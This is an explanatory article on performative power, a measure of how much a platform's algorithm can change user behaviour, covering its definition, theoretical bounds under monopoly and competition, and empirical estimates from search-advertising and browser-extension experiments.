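# Performative power: measuring how far a platform's algorithm can shift what people do

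## What performative power measures

Performative power measures how much a firm that runs an algorithm can change the behaviour of the people who use its service. The firm might be a search engine, a video site or an online shop whose algorithm decides what each visitor sees and in what order. The more a change to the algorithm would alter what people watch, click on or produce, the more performative power the firm has. The computer scientists Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced the measure in *Performative Power* (2022). They proposed it as a way for competition authorities to reason about digital platforms without first settling which market a platform belongs to.

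### Why platforms strain the usual measures

Competition authorities look for market power, which the OECD's *The evolving concept of market power in the digital economy* (2022) defines as a firm's ability to keep prices above, or quality below, a competitive level. An investigation usually begins with market definition, or deciding which products and firms compete. The standard tool is a thought experiment in which investigators imagine that a single firm controls a narrow group of products and ask whether it could profitably impose a small, lasting price rise, conventionally 5 to 10%. If too many customers would leave, the investigators add the products those customers would turn to and repeat the test. The relevant market is the smallest group for which the price rise would be profitable, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains in *European Commission adopts revised market definition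 notice*.

Once the market's boundaries are drawn, an economist can compute market shares. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000. The Lerner index, which dates from 1934, measures pricing power directly. It is the gap between a firm's price and its marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), divided by the price. Under perfect competition the gap is zero.

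A video site that charges viewers nothing and sells advertising fits none of this well. The price test can't be applied to its viewers, because ten per cent of zero is still zero. The European Commission adopted a revised notice on market definition on 8 February 2024, its first revision in 27 years according to *The European Commission’s Revised Market Definition Notice* (Vandenborre, Leshev and Uebele, 2024). *A new EU market definition notice fit for new market realities* (HSF Kramer, 2024) explains that the notice treats the price test mainly as a conceptual framework, which the Commission has no obligation to apply, and that for free products the Commission has looked instead at a small, lasting fall in quality. The American Antitrust Institute (2020) had already doubted that a quality test could work in practice. An authority would need to measure quality precisely enough to say what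 fall corresponds to a 5 to 10% price rise, and then estimate how that fall would affect the firm's revenue.

The Lerner index is undefined where the price is zero, because it divides by the price. Advertisers do pay, but Hardt and colleagues object that nobody knows what a competitive digital market would look like, so there is nothing to compare the margin with. They object to market share because a firm with a large share may have little power over its users when opening an account is easy and usually free. Market share also counts an idle account as much as one used daily.

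Platforms also serve several groups, so a platform's shares of viewers, advertisers and revenue can differ. The OECD concludes that no single share can describe such a market, although the cases it surveyed suggest that authorities have handled this difficulty better than the computer scientists' account implies. The Italian authority separated active users from the rest when it examined Amazon. In the Google Shopping case, the European Commission counted searches because searching is free and reliable figures for the revenue from individual searches were hard to get.

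*Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms* (2019), a report by more than 30 academics, policymakers and other experts, warned that the complexity of many-sided markets could make market definition another obstacle to antitrust enforcement. In a report for the European Commission the same year, Jacques Crémer, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and Heike Schweitzer recommended "less emphasis on analysis of market definition" and more on how a firm's conduct does harm. Hardt and colleagues present performative power as a response to that recommendation.

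### Predictions that change what they predict

The name comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that studies predictions that change what they predict. In 1928, long before the field existed, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the economy it described, and concluded that statistics and theory alone could not make economic forecasting possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give two present-day examples. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video shows it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the prediction helps to fulfil itself. A navigation service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. In the framework that Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic,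 Mendler-Dünner and Hardt set out in 2020, each model a firm could deploy has its own distribution of data, the one that would arise after the model was deployed. How much these distributions differ depends partly on who is predicting. Millions of drivers follow a dominant navigation service, and if it lost half of them to a rival, its forecasts would move less traffic. If power makes predictions performative in this way, the strength of the effect can serve as a gauge of the power, which is the idea behind performative power.

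### The definition and its parts

Hardt and colleagues define the performative power of a firm as

**P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]**

Here U is the set of participants and |U| is their number. For each participant u, z(u) is the current value of the data point of interest, such as minutes watched or links clicked. F is the action set, the alternative algorithms or page layouts that the investigator supposes the firm could deploy. For an action f in F, z_f(u) is the participant's potential outcome, meaning what u would do if the firm took that action. The function dist measures the distance between z(u) and z_f(u), which is zero when nothing changes. E is the expected value, used because behaviour is partly random. Summing the expected distances over the participants and dividing by |U| gives the average for one action, and "sup" (supremum) is the largest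 average that the actions in F can reach or approach.

P is measured in the units of whatever the investigator chose to record, so nobody can rank a P of six minutes against a P of 0.2 clicks. Adding an action to F can raise P but never lower it. Because P is the largest of the averages, the effect of any one action in F gives a lower bound on P, which is useful because no investigator can try everything a platform might do. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024), which used the measure in an experiment on search results, describes it as a family of definitions whose meaning depends on how the investigator fills in the parts.

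The expected distance can be above zero even when a change of algorithm has no effect on a viewer. Suppose someone watches either 10 or 30 minutes a day, decided by a coin toss, under both the old algorithm and the new one. If a separate toss decides each potential outcome, the two differ by 20 minutes half the time, and the expected distance is 10. If one toss decides both, the distance is zero. Nobody can tell from data which is right, because the same person can't be observed on the same day under both algorithms. An investigator can avoid the problem by recording a probability or a long-run average instead of a single day's behaviour. Hardt and colleagues do this when they analyse display slots, where z(u) is the set of probabilities that a viewer consumes each item.

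### One platform, two kinds of participant

Suppose a video platform predicts how long each viewer would watch each channel and recommends the channels with the longest predicted times. Hardt and colleagues apply the definition of performative power to such a platform in two ways.

If the participants are creators, the data point z(u) is a list of features of creator u's channel, and P measures how far the platform could shift what creators make by changing how it scores them. Creators who notice that the algorithm favours long videos will make longer ones, and they may also change the type of video or the description. The choice of distance depends on which effects the investigator is worried about. An investigator worried about the burden on creators would weight each change by the effort and money it takes, while one worried about the audience would weight it by its effect on viewers.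 The paper's theoretical work also uses this version, in a model called strategic classification, where people adjust their features to win a favourable decision.

For viewers, let z(u) be the minutes that viewer u spends on one genre, such as radical political content, and let the distance be the absolute difference in minutes. P then measures how far the platform could shift consumption of that genre by changing its recommendations. This result may differ from the one for creators, since a platform might have a lot of power over creators who depend on their channels for income but little over viewers who have plenty else to watch.

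In an invented example, four people watch 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes of the genre, and the platform has two alternative algorithms.

| Viewer | Minutes now | Under action 1 | Distance | Under action 2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 35 | 5 | 64 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 20 | 124 | 24 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 5 | 31 | 6 |

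With these two actions P is 6, the larger of the two average distances.

Action 1 does not change total viewing, so an analyst who compared only average watch time before and after would report no effect, even though every viewer's habits had changed. Performative power captures the change because it measures how far each person's behavior moves and then averages those distances, so gains and losses cannot cancel.

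Real experiments usually report the net figure. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that switched off personalised recommendations for some users of the platform TipTop. Those users viewed on average 35 fewer posts in a month than users who kept the personalised feed, who viewed about 250. Some people may have viewed more posts without personalisation, which would have offset part of the fall. The average distance is therefore at least 35, leaving sampling error aside. If the action set includes switching off personalisation and the outcome is posts viewed per month, 35 is an estimate of a lower bound on P for that population.

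Action 2 determines the value of P, yet it leaves three of the four viewers unchanged and moves the fourth from 40 minutes to 64. P would also be 6 if the platform had moved all four viewers by six minutes each. Because P is an average, it can't distinguish these two cases, which is a weakness for someone concerned about compulsive viewing. Hardt and colleagues note that one could build a version around effects that differ from person to person, but they do not pursue it. An investigator could at least publish the spread of individual distances beside the average where the data permit.

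### Which actions count

The definition itself does not limit the action set F, so F can include blanking the page. Any firm can do this, and even a village newspaper could move all its website's readers this way. If the video platform did it, its four viewers would drop from 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes to zero, and the average distance would be 25, which is the average time they now spend watching. P in this example would then measure how much people use the service. It would not measure the platform's ability to steer them.

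Changing the outcome helps a little. If z(u) counts viewing of the genre on every site, and viewers would watch as much of it elsewhere, blanking the page doesn't change z(u). But the investigator then needs data from the whole internet, and a platform without close rivals would still score highly for an action that would ruin it. Restricting F to actions the firm might plausibly take is more practical.

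The researchers' own applications contain restrictions of this kind. In their analysis of display slots, Hardt and colleagues count an empty slot as one of the items a platform can show, but they allow only small changes to the scores by which the platform ranks its items, no larger than the widest gap between any viewer's top two. In their model of competing firms, they admit only algorithms on which the firm does not lose money. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose page layouts that were "conservative and implementable". The old price test also needs such restrictions. A hypothetical monopolist could multiply its prices by a hundred, so the test is meaningful only because the price rise must be small and profitable.

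Each restriction requires a judgement. Someone has to choose and defend a threshold for "small" actions. To decide which actions are "profitable", an investigator has to know how the firm makes its money. For the authors, one attraction of the measure was that an investigator need not even know what the firm is trying to achieve. That is still true when estimating the effect of a given action, but not when using profit to decide which actions belong in the set.

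### How much knowledge of the market it needs

Hardt and colleagues write that performative power is identifiable with "minimal knowledge of the market, its internals, participants, products, or prices". Their best argument for this is that the measurement reflects competition even from rivals a regulator has overlooked, because users who can easily go elsewhere respond differently when the algorithm changes. Market shares, by contrast, will be too high if the regulator defines the market too narrowly and misses a rival.

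The same paper leaves open how best to apply the definition to a given marketplace. It warns that a regulator who wants fine-grained conclusions about harm, which it distinguishes from power, must choose the actions, the population and the recorded features carefully. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a meaningful application is at the investigator's discretion and "requires substantial domain knowledge". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that the concept's legal relevance depends on how one applies it.

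The claim and the admission are compatible only if the claim is narrow. Once an investigator has fixed the participants, the actions, the outcome and the distance, the remaining problem is one of cause and effect and requires no model of the market. Fixing those four things does require some understanding of the market, and part of the old argument over boundaries returns there. Suppose the four viewers are joined by four people who never open the platform and whom neither algorithm would affect. The average distance under action 2 falls from 6 to 3, and P halves, though the platform and its algorithms have not changed. A firm therefore has a reason to argue for a wide population, much as it would once have argued for a wide market to shrink its share.

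## What the theory says about monopoly, competition and steering

A large P means that a firm could change people's behaviour, but not necessarily that it would gain by doing so. Hardt and colleagues examine whether a firm that wants accurate predictions would gain. They then use a simple market model to check whether P rises with monopoly and falls with competition, as economists would expect of a measure of power.

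### Learning and steering

A firm can improve its predictions by fitting a model to the data it already has. This is ex-ante optimization, or learning. It can also choose a model for the reactions it will provoke, so that people's behaviour shifts toward what the model predicts well. This is ex-post optimization, or steering. For example, a video site is learning when it trains on last month's viewing data, and steering when it rewards creators for consistency because consistent channels have more predictable audiences. Steering requires experiments or an explicit model of how people respond, in addition to historical data.

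Let R(φ, θ) be the average loss, or prediction error, of model θ on the data that arise while model φ is in use. After deploying θ, the firm suffers the loss PR(θ) = R(θ, θ), which splits into two parts:

**PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]**

Learning minimises the first part, treating data from an earlier model φ as fixed, and produces the model θ_SL. Steering minimises the whole sum and produces θ_PO. Hardt and colleagues prove that

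**PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4·L_z·P**

Here L_z is the most the loss can change per unit of distance the data move. The action set used to define P has to include every model the firm could deploy. If L_z = 1 and P = 0.01, steering can reduce the loss by at most 0.04.

The proof measures the gap between two distributions by the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one into the other. Whatever the firm deploys, the new data lie within P of the current data, because moving each participant from z(u) to z_f(u) turns one into the other and the average move is at most P. Any two reachable distributions therefore lie within 2P of each other. Evaluating θ_SL on the old data, collected under φ, instead of the data it produces changes its loss by at most 2·L_z·P. On the old data θ_SL does at least as well as θ_PO, because the firm chose it to minimize loss there. Evaluating θ_PO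 on the data it produces instead of the old data changes its loss by at most another 2·L_z·P, so the loss of θ_SL exceeds that of θ_PO by at most 4·L_z·P when each is evaluated on the data it produces. If φ is the model now in use, the old data are the current data, so each change is at most L_z·P and the bound falls to 2·L_z·P.

A loan example shows how loose the bound can be. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank whose predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the bank predicted a 50% repayment rate for everyone, one group of applicants would repay 70% of the time and another 30%. For every ten points the bank moves a prediction away from 50%, the true rate moves two points in the same direction.

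| | Predictions | True rates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that learns | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Bank that steers | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The steering bank exaggerates its predictions, so they are further from the true rates, but the outcomes have become easier to predict. The second group now repays less often than it would have otherwise. If the investigator records each applicant's probability of repayment, P is 0.1 and L_z is 1, so the bound allows a gain of up to 0.4, although the actual gain is about 0.01.

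Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the bound need not be tight, so high power does not prove that a platform gains from steering. A platform might be able to shift all its viewers from mornings to evenings without predicting their choices any better. Steering can also make learning harder. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) applies its results to data on job seekers and finds that the more people a model assigns to training, the weaker the guarantee that what it learns from a sample holds for the whole population.

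Low power is more informative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm with no performative power to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price, because such a firm can only adapt to conditions as they are. But applying the bound requires an upper limit on P, and measuring the effect of a single action gives only a lower limit. A small measured effect therefore can't show that a firm has nothing to gain from steering.

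### When people adapt to a threshold

Hardt and colleagues study monopoly using strategic classification, a model in which people change their features to win acceptance. Acceptance is worth γ to each person, and an outside option that takes no effort is worth β. The surplus is Δγ = γ − β, or zero if the outside option is better. People change their features only if the effort required is no more than Δγ, and they make as little effort as they can.

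Their bound on a monopolist's power is

**P ≤ 2·L·Δγ**

where L is the largest ratio between the investigator's distance and the participant's cost. Nobody will go further from their original features than Δγ pays for. A person's current and new positions both lie within that range, so the cost of getting from one to the other is at most 2Δγ, and L converts cost into distance. When the outside option is as good as the service, P is zero even though there is only one firm.

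Suppose people's original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each point of change costs one unit, and acceptance is worth 10 with no outside option. Then L = 1 and the bound is 20. An outside option worth 7 would cut it to 6. If the firm's threshold is 71, people who started between 61 and 71 have raised their scores to 71 and everyone else has stayed where they were. If the firm raises the threshold to 81, people who started between 71 and 81 raise their scores by 5 points on average, while those who had moved up to 71 return to their original scores, an average drop of 5 points. Each group is a tenth of the population, so the average movement across everyone is 1 point, and no other single threshold produces more.

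A firm that can set a separate rule for each person has far more power, because it can find the farthest point each person is willing to reach and accept them only there. Most people in the example would then move 10 points. Those who had already climbed would move 15 on average, since the firm could send someone who went from 61 to 71 down to 51. P rises from 1 to 10.5, and no rule could achieve more, because everyone is going as far as they are willing to. This result assumes that the action set includes every conceivable rule, including many that no business would want, such as rewarding people for getting worse.

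The paper also works out what a steering monopolist would do with one threshold. Suppose the chance that a person is a good match is (s/100)², where s is their original score, so that it passes 50% at about 71. A firm that ignores people's reactions sets its threshold there. Everyone from 61 up then gets in, including people who are more likely than not to be bad matches. A steering firm adds Δγ, which is 10 here, and sets the threshold at 81. Only people who started at 71 or above will reach it, so the firm accepts exactly the people it wanted. Those who started between 71 and 81 are worse off than under a threshold of 71, which would have let them in without any effort. A person who started at 71 has to move up the full 10 units and ends up no better off than without the service.

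For a firm at the lower threshold, P is provably at most 2Δγ and at least Δγ/2 times the share of people whose original scores lie within Δγ/2 above the threshold. In the example, these bounds are 20 and 0.25, and the true value is 1. The upper bound is loose because a threshold only moves people upwards from their original scores, and no one's two positions can be more than Δγ apart. The earlier bound on the gain from steering gives no figure here because the loss jumps as a score crosses the threshold, so L_z is not finite.

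### People who respond differently

Real people may not calculate like this. In 2021, before they proposed performative power, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt criticised the assumption that people do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that it produces abrupt jumps in behaviour that often don't match reality, and that it leads firms to rules that are especially burdensome for the people they judge. Kolkman, Athmer and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Strategic classification made practical*, tested a learning method built for strategic users on a population in which only some users were strategic. The accuracy of its linear models fell in proportion to the number of users who did not act strategically, though a non-linear model held up. In the example above, if half the people at every score never adapted, P would halve. The monopolist's threshold of 81 would also shut out good matches who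 had not raised their scores to reach it.

Departures from rationality can raise power too. The bound 2·L·Δγ depends on users never spending more on a service than it is worth to them, but a compulsive user may do so. Hardt and colleagues list vulnerability to addiction among the weaknesses that platforms can exploit, so the bound is least reliable for platforms that exploit addiction, which may be the ones that cause the most concern.

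The model also assumes that people know the rule they are responding to. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues drop this assumption and let an institution disclose one model while using another. They prove that the institution can achieve a lower loss this way than by ordinary steering. The bank above could tell applicants that the first group is certain to repay and the second certain to default. True rates would then move to 80% and 20%, and the bank would privately use those figures. Its error would fall to 0.16, compared with 0.183 for a bank that steers honestly. They also find that institutions' concern about harming their reputation or losing users does not restrain deception enough to protect people.

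### Two firms with identical services

In Bertrand's model of price competition, two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until the price equals the cost and neither makes a profit. Hardt and colleagues reach a similar result in a model where firms compete on thresholds. People go to the firm with the lower threshold and choose at random if the thresholds are equal. A firm gains one unit for each good match it accepts and loses one for each bad match.

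A firm with a threshold of 81 would lose everyone to a rival at 80, so the two undercut each other until the people they accept are half good matches and half bad. In the running example, this happens at a threshold of about 47, and people who started at 37 or above will change their features to reach it. Such an equilibrium exists only if fewer than half of the whole population are good matches, and here a third are. If one firm raises its threshold, its customers all move to the rival and behave as before. If it lowers its threshold, it wins every customer but makes a loss because it takes on people who are mostly bad matches. The paper's assumptions allow only actions that do not lose the firm money. None of the allowed actions changes anyone's features, so each firm has P = 0.

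The result depends heavily on the restriction on losses. If the action set included a cut from 47 to 37, the firm would attract everyone and people would move by 1 point on average, as much as the monopolist could achieve with a single threshold. Firms do sometimes accept losses to drive out a rival. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) simulates repeated price competition between learning algorithms in which firms can drop out. Predatory pricing consistently emerges in equilibrium, and in one three-firm case the two survivors then raise their prices. An investigator who excludes every loss-making action would miss this kind of power.

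People can still face burdens when firms have zero power. Those who started between 37 and 47 still spend up to 10 units each to get in. Neither firm can change this alone without losing money, but if both raised their thresholds together, people would have no other firm to turn to.

### Many firms, and firms that act together

Power declines more gradually in a second model, where C firms share a population evenly and each person picks one at random. When one firm changes its algorithm, only its own share of people respond, so its power is at most 1/C of a monopolist's. Two firms can therefore each have up to half a monopolist's power, even though two firms with identical services had none in the first model. The models differ in whether customers leave when a firm changes its algorithm, so the number of firms alone doesn't determine how much power each has.

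If all the firms want to minimise the same loss, each one behaves more like a firm that only learns as the number of firms, C, grows. In the loan example, a single bank predicts 83% for the better group, two banks would each predict 79%, and ten would each predict 76%. The predictions approach 75%, where prediction and true rate agree. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a point performatively stable, because the data that result from using the model give the firm no reason to change it.

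Firms that collude regain the monopolist's power. Ten banks acting as one would return to 83%, but measuring any one of them alone would reveal at most a tenth of that power. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without a secret agreement, since the same large investors may own shares in many competitors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey leaves the effect of mergers, market entry and common ownership on P to future work.

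Real markets rarely divide so neatly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) studies a more general case, in which each firm's data depend on the models of all the others. For example, several navigation apps together determine how long a commute takes. The 1/C rule no longer follows in this case, because one firm's change can also affect people who use its rivals.

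### When leaving is costly

The zero-power result holds only if customers leave at the slightest disadvantage. With a switching cost of 3 units, a firm at 47 could raise its threshold by up to 3 points before anyone preferred the rival. Some customers would move up to meet the higher threshold and others would stop trying, so the firm's power would no longer be zero. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) reviews studies that link lower switching costs to higher user turnover and stronger competition, though some researchers dispute that this always holds.

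Social networks add another obstacle to leaving, because someone who leaves alone loses their contacts. *From Centrality Discounts to Centrality Premia* (2026) gives this as the reason a dominant network is hard to dislodge. The obstacle may be smaller where people can rebuild their connections. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) followed academics who moved from Twitter to Bluesky and found that those who rebuilt their network on the first day stayed longer and posted more. Academics have stable public identities and are easy to find again, which may not be true of other users.

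Data can keep people on a platform even when they have no contacts there to lose. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms whose recommendations improve with the number of users. If one platform has all the users, anyone who switches by themselves gets a service that has learned from only one user. A rival therefore can't enter, and the incumbent has to offer only slightly more than a lone user could get elsewhere. It can choose among algorithms of very different quality without losing anyone, a freedom that the two-firm result rules out. Sharing data between the platforms does not fully solve the problem. Trying out uncertain options then produces information that benefits everyone, so each user prefers a platform that leaves this to the other, and both platforms explore too little.

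Giving platforms more models to choose from does not always help users. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) gives an example in which two platforms serve different tastes until a new model that suits most people becomes available. Both platforms adopt it, users with minority tastes lose out, and total welfare falls from 0.85 to 0.84.

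## How it has been estimated

The effect of any one permitted action is a lower bound on P, so an investigator can estimate a minimum for a firm's power from a single change to its service. Researchers have so far estimated such lower bounds.

### Swapping two items for everyone

Hardt and colleagues propose a method called discrete display design, which lets investigators reuse existing studies of how much an item's position on a page matters. Suppose a platform scores every item for each viewer and shows the top two, with the higher-scoring item in the more prominent slot. The causal effect of position, β, is the average change in viewers' probability of choosing the higher-scoring item when the two items swap places.

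The data point z(u) lists the probability that viewer u chooses each item, counting "nothing" as an item, and the distance adds up the absolute changes in these probabilities. The action set allows changes to the scores just large enough to reverse any viewer's top two, so it includes a scoring rule that swaps them for everyone at once. P is at least the average distance this swap produces. For each viewer, that distance is at least the change in the top item's probability alone. The average size of those changes is at least the size of their average, which is β. Therefore

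**P ≥ β**

Suppose a viewer chooses the top item 40% of the time, the second item 20% and nothing 40%, and the swap changes these figures to 25%, 33% and 42%. The top item's probability falls by 0.15, but the total distance is 0.15 + 0.13 + 0.02 = 0.30, twice as much. This is because the probabilities add up to one, so the other options together gain what the top item loses. The definition therefore supports a stronger bound, P ≥ 2β, although Hardt and colleagues use only P ≥ β.

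The method also assumes that viewers do not affect one another. A study of position typically swaps items for some viewers while others see the old order, whereas the hypothetical action swaps them for everyone. The two effects are the same only if what one viewer sees does not influence what another chooses. That is plausible for search ads, but less so for a video site where people send each other links.

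### Near-ties in search advertising

Hardt and colleagues apply the method to a study of Google ads by Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*. Comparing click rates between slots would exaggerate the effect of position, because the ads that win the top slot tend to be ones people would click anyway. Google ranked ads by a score based partly on the advertiser's bid and the ad's expected click rate. When two ads had almost the same score, their order was close to random, so Narayanan and Kalyanam compared ads that had narrowly won a slot with ads that had narrowly missed it.

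This required the scores of competing advertisers, which outsiders don't normally see. Zimmerman (2015), in *Sridhar Narayanan*, explains that the data came from four large retailers. One had bought the other three, but all four kept advertising separately for a time.

An ad in the first slot received 0.0048 more clicks per showing than it would have in the second, or about one extra click for every 208 showings. Treating each search as a separate viewer, Hardt and colleagues conclude that P ≥ 0.0048. The average click rate in the second slot was 0.02326, so the gain was about 21%, which they regard as a substantial ability to shape what people click. The absolute gain looks small because few people click on any given ad. Since P measures absolute change, an investigator also needs the original click rate to judge whether a value is large.

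The estimate comes only from near-ties, but the hypothetical action also swaps ads where the top one is a much better match, and the data don't show whether the effect would be the same there. The estimate also depends on which slots are compared. Zimmerman reports that moving from third to second place brought no extra clicks, even though advertisers paid much more for the higher slot. A study of only those two slots would have given a lower bound of zero for the same firm.

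### Working from ordinary records

Many platforms offer no convenient near-ties. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, ask what an auditor could learn from ordinary records of what a platform recommended and what people then watched. But recommendations depend on past viewing. If the algorithm always recommends the same videos to people with the same history, the auditor never sees how such people respond to different recommendations, and can't separate the algorithm's influence from that of taste.

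Their model follows viewing c and recommendations a from week to week:

**c(t) = f(c(t−1)) + g(a(t−1)) + shock(t)**

**a(t) = h(c(t)) + r(a(t−1))**

The function f describes how far habits persist, and g is the effect of recommendations, which the auditor wants to know. The function h describes how the platform responds to recent viewing, and r describes how much of last week's recommendations it carries forward. The shocks are changes in viewing unrelated to the platform, such as a surge of interest in cryptocurrency after a price rise.

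Cheng and colleagues prove that an auditor can recover the effect if independent shocks change what people watch in each of the two preceding weeks and the platform's recommendations respond to them. Suppose a shock in week 1 makes some people watch more cryptocurrency videos, and the platform recommends more to them. A second shock in week 2 brings people who watched different amounts in week 1 to the same level of viewing. Their recommendations still differ, because the platform carries forward some of the previous week's recommendations. Any average difference in what they watch in week 3 must then come from the recommendations. With only one shock, the auditor generally cannot make this comparison, although one can be enough if all the relationships are linear and the records go back further.

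These conditions are demanding because the shocks must be able to push viewing to any level, and last week's viewing and recommendations must capture everything from the past that matters. The researchers argue that an auditor can include long-standing habits in the description of each week. They tested the value of a short history on American avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the platform's action. When they adjusted for one earlier period, they could make every comparison they needed. When they adjusted for nine, about 26% of the data had histories with no high-price case to compare. They also ran simulations, but did not apply the method to a platform.

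### The Powermeter experiment

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues experimented on Google and Bing without the companies' cooperation, using a Chrome extension called Powermeter that rearranged search results on participants' screens. As each results page loaded, the extension hid it, applied a randomly chosen layout and revealed it, all within about 40 milliseconds. Anyone who repeated a search got the same layout. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the websites people visited.

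Some participants' searches kept the original layout, for comparison. Three of the six altered layouts swapped ordinary search results: the first with the second, the first with the third, or the second with the third. The fourth hid the shopping boxes, which display products with pictures, and the fifth hid both the boxes and the ads at the top. The sixth hid the boxes and ads and also swapped the first two results. On Bing, where the researchers expected little data, the only change they tested was swapping the first two results.

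The researchers recruited 85 people through personal contacts and email, and the extension recorded 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. They kept 45,625 of these after discarding clicks from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour, and clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results.

The performativity gap is the change in a result's click rate when the page is rearranged. Algorithmic distortion is that gap as a share of the original click rate. When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, its click rate fell from 43% to 24%, a gap of 19 percentage points and a distortion of 44%. Moving it down two places produced a gap of 27 points, more than half its original click rate. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it dropped to third.

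Whichever result came first received the most clicks on average, but relevance still mattered, because Google's first choice attracted more clicks in that slot than other results did when moved there. The researchers also found a larger effect for searches with more candidate results, perhaps because the top results were then closer in relevance, but they do not present that pattern as causal.

The experiment tested the combination of changes at issue in the Google Shopping case on searches where Google normally showed a shopping box. The browser extension could not add boxes, so pages with the box hidden served as the baseline.

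| Change to the page | Share of clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Adding the box | 23% |
| Adding the box and ads | 44% |
| Adding the box and moving the result down one place | 53% |
| Adding the box and ads and moving the result down one place | 66% |

The rise from 44% to 66% implies that, with the box and ads already on the page, demoting the first result reduced its remaining clicks by about 39%. Searches with a box made up only 3.2% of the recorded events, fewer than 2,000 clicks across all layouts, so these figures are much less certain than those for ordinary results.

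The effect of demotion appeared even larger on Bing, but the sample was only about 600 searches and the researchers advise caution. Even a precise figure would not show that Bing was the more powerful company, because the measure covers only searches that people have already chosen to make on each engine and does not account for how many searches each one handles.

The participants were a convenience sample, and the researchers could compare them with other users only by age and language. But they note that the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place demotion in the UK, which suggests that the result is not limited to their sample. The experiment measured only clicks, so it could not show whether people found what they wanted or bought anything. The extension also sent data only when someone clicked, so the rates appear to leave out searches that ended without a click.

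The changes had to be small because the experiment assumes that the layout shown for one search does not affect how the person behaves on the next. This assumption would fail if people noticed that their results had become worse. The Commission's investigation had included a test on Bing, which, according to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality. Powermeter's early users gave no sign of noticing its changes.

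People click on the first result partly because they have learned to trust the ranking, and Powermeter measures what happens while that trust is intact. If Google permanently put worse results first, users might learn to look further down the page or switch to another search engine. The lasting effect could then be smaller than the measured one, so the experiment's lower bound on Google's power to redirect clicks applies to the short run and not necessarily to a period of several years.

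### What an experiment can identify

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues connect their click rates to P by recording an outcome of 1 if a search leads to a click on the original first result and 0 if it does not. This brings back the coin-toss problem in the definition. Suppose a new layout has no effect, so that the probability of a click is 0.43 under both layouts. If the two potential outcomes are independent, one is a click and the other is not with probability

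**2 × 0.43 × 0.57 ≈ 0.49**

The expected distance is then 0.49, although the layout does nothing.

The measured fall from 43% to 24% is ambiguous in the same way. The expected distance is 0.19 if every search that leads to a click on the demoted result would also have led to one under the original layout, 0.46 if the two outcomes are independent, and 0.67 if no search would lead to a click under both layouts. More data would not settle which figure is right.

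The researchers' proof uses only the difference in rates, and 0.19 is a valid lower bound in all three cases. But P, defined this way, partly measures how unpredictable clicks are. Recording each search's probability of a click instead removes the ambiguity, and the experiment still gives the same lower bound.

The difference in rates would still understate the average distance if demotion reduced clicks on some searches and increased them on others, because those changes would partly cancel. Splitting the searches into groups and averaging the size of the change in each would recover some of the difference, though random error would inflate the result if the groups were small.

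### Hiding Google's AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to study the AI-written summaries that Google places on many results pages. They recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States and followed each for two weeks in January and February 2026. They randomly assigned 396 people to keep the ordinary Google page and 374 to a version in which the extension hid the summaries and moved the remaining results up to fill the space. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

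PPC Land, a trade publication, reports the figures from the paper's June 2026 revision. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.37 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to outside websites) per search. People whose extension hid it made 0.62, so the summaries reduced organic clicks by 39.8%. The summaries also raised the share of searches with no visit to an outside site from 54% to 73%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no summary, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

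Google has argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how often they went straight back. The summaries also did not measurably improve satisfaction, perceived quality of information or ease of finding it. Links inside the summaries did little to make up for the lost traffic, accounting for about 8% of all clicks, according to an article by Agarwal and Sen for the website ProMarket.

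The study was about publishers' traffic, and treating it as a measurement of performative power is an inference from the definition. If the outcome is the expected number of organic clicks per search, and the action set includes hiding the summaries, then P is at least 0.25 for searches that trigger a summary. Summaries appeared on about 41% of searches, so the lower bound across all searches is about 0.10. These numbers can't be compared with Powermeter's, which concern a single result's share of clicks.

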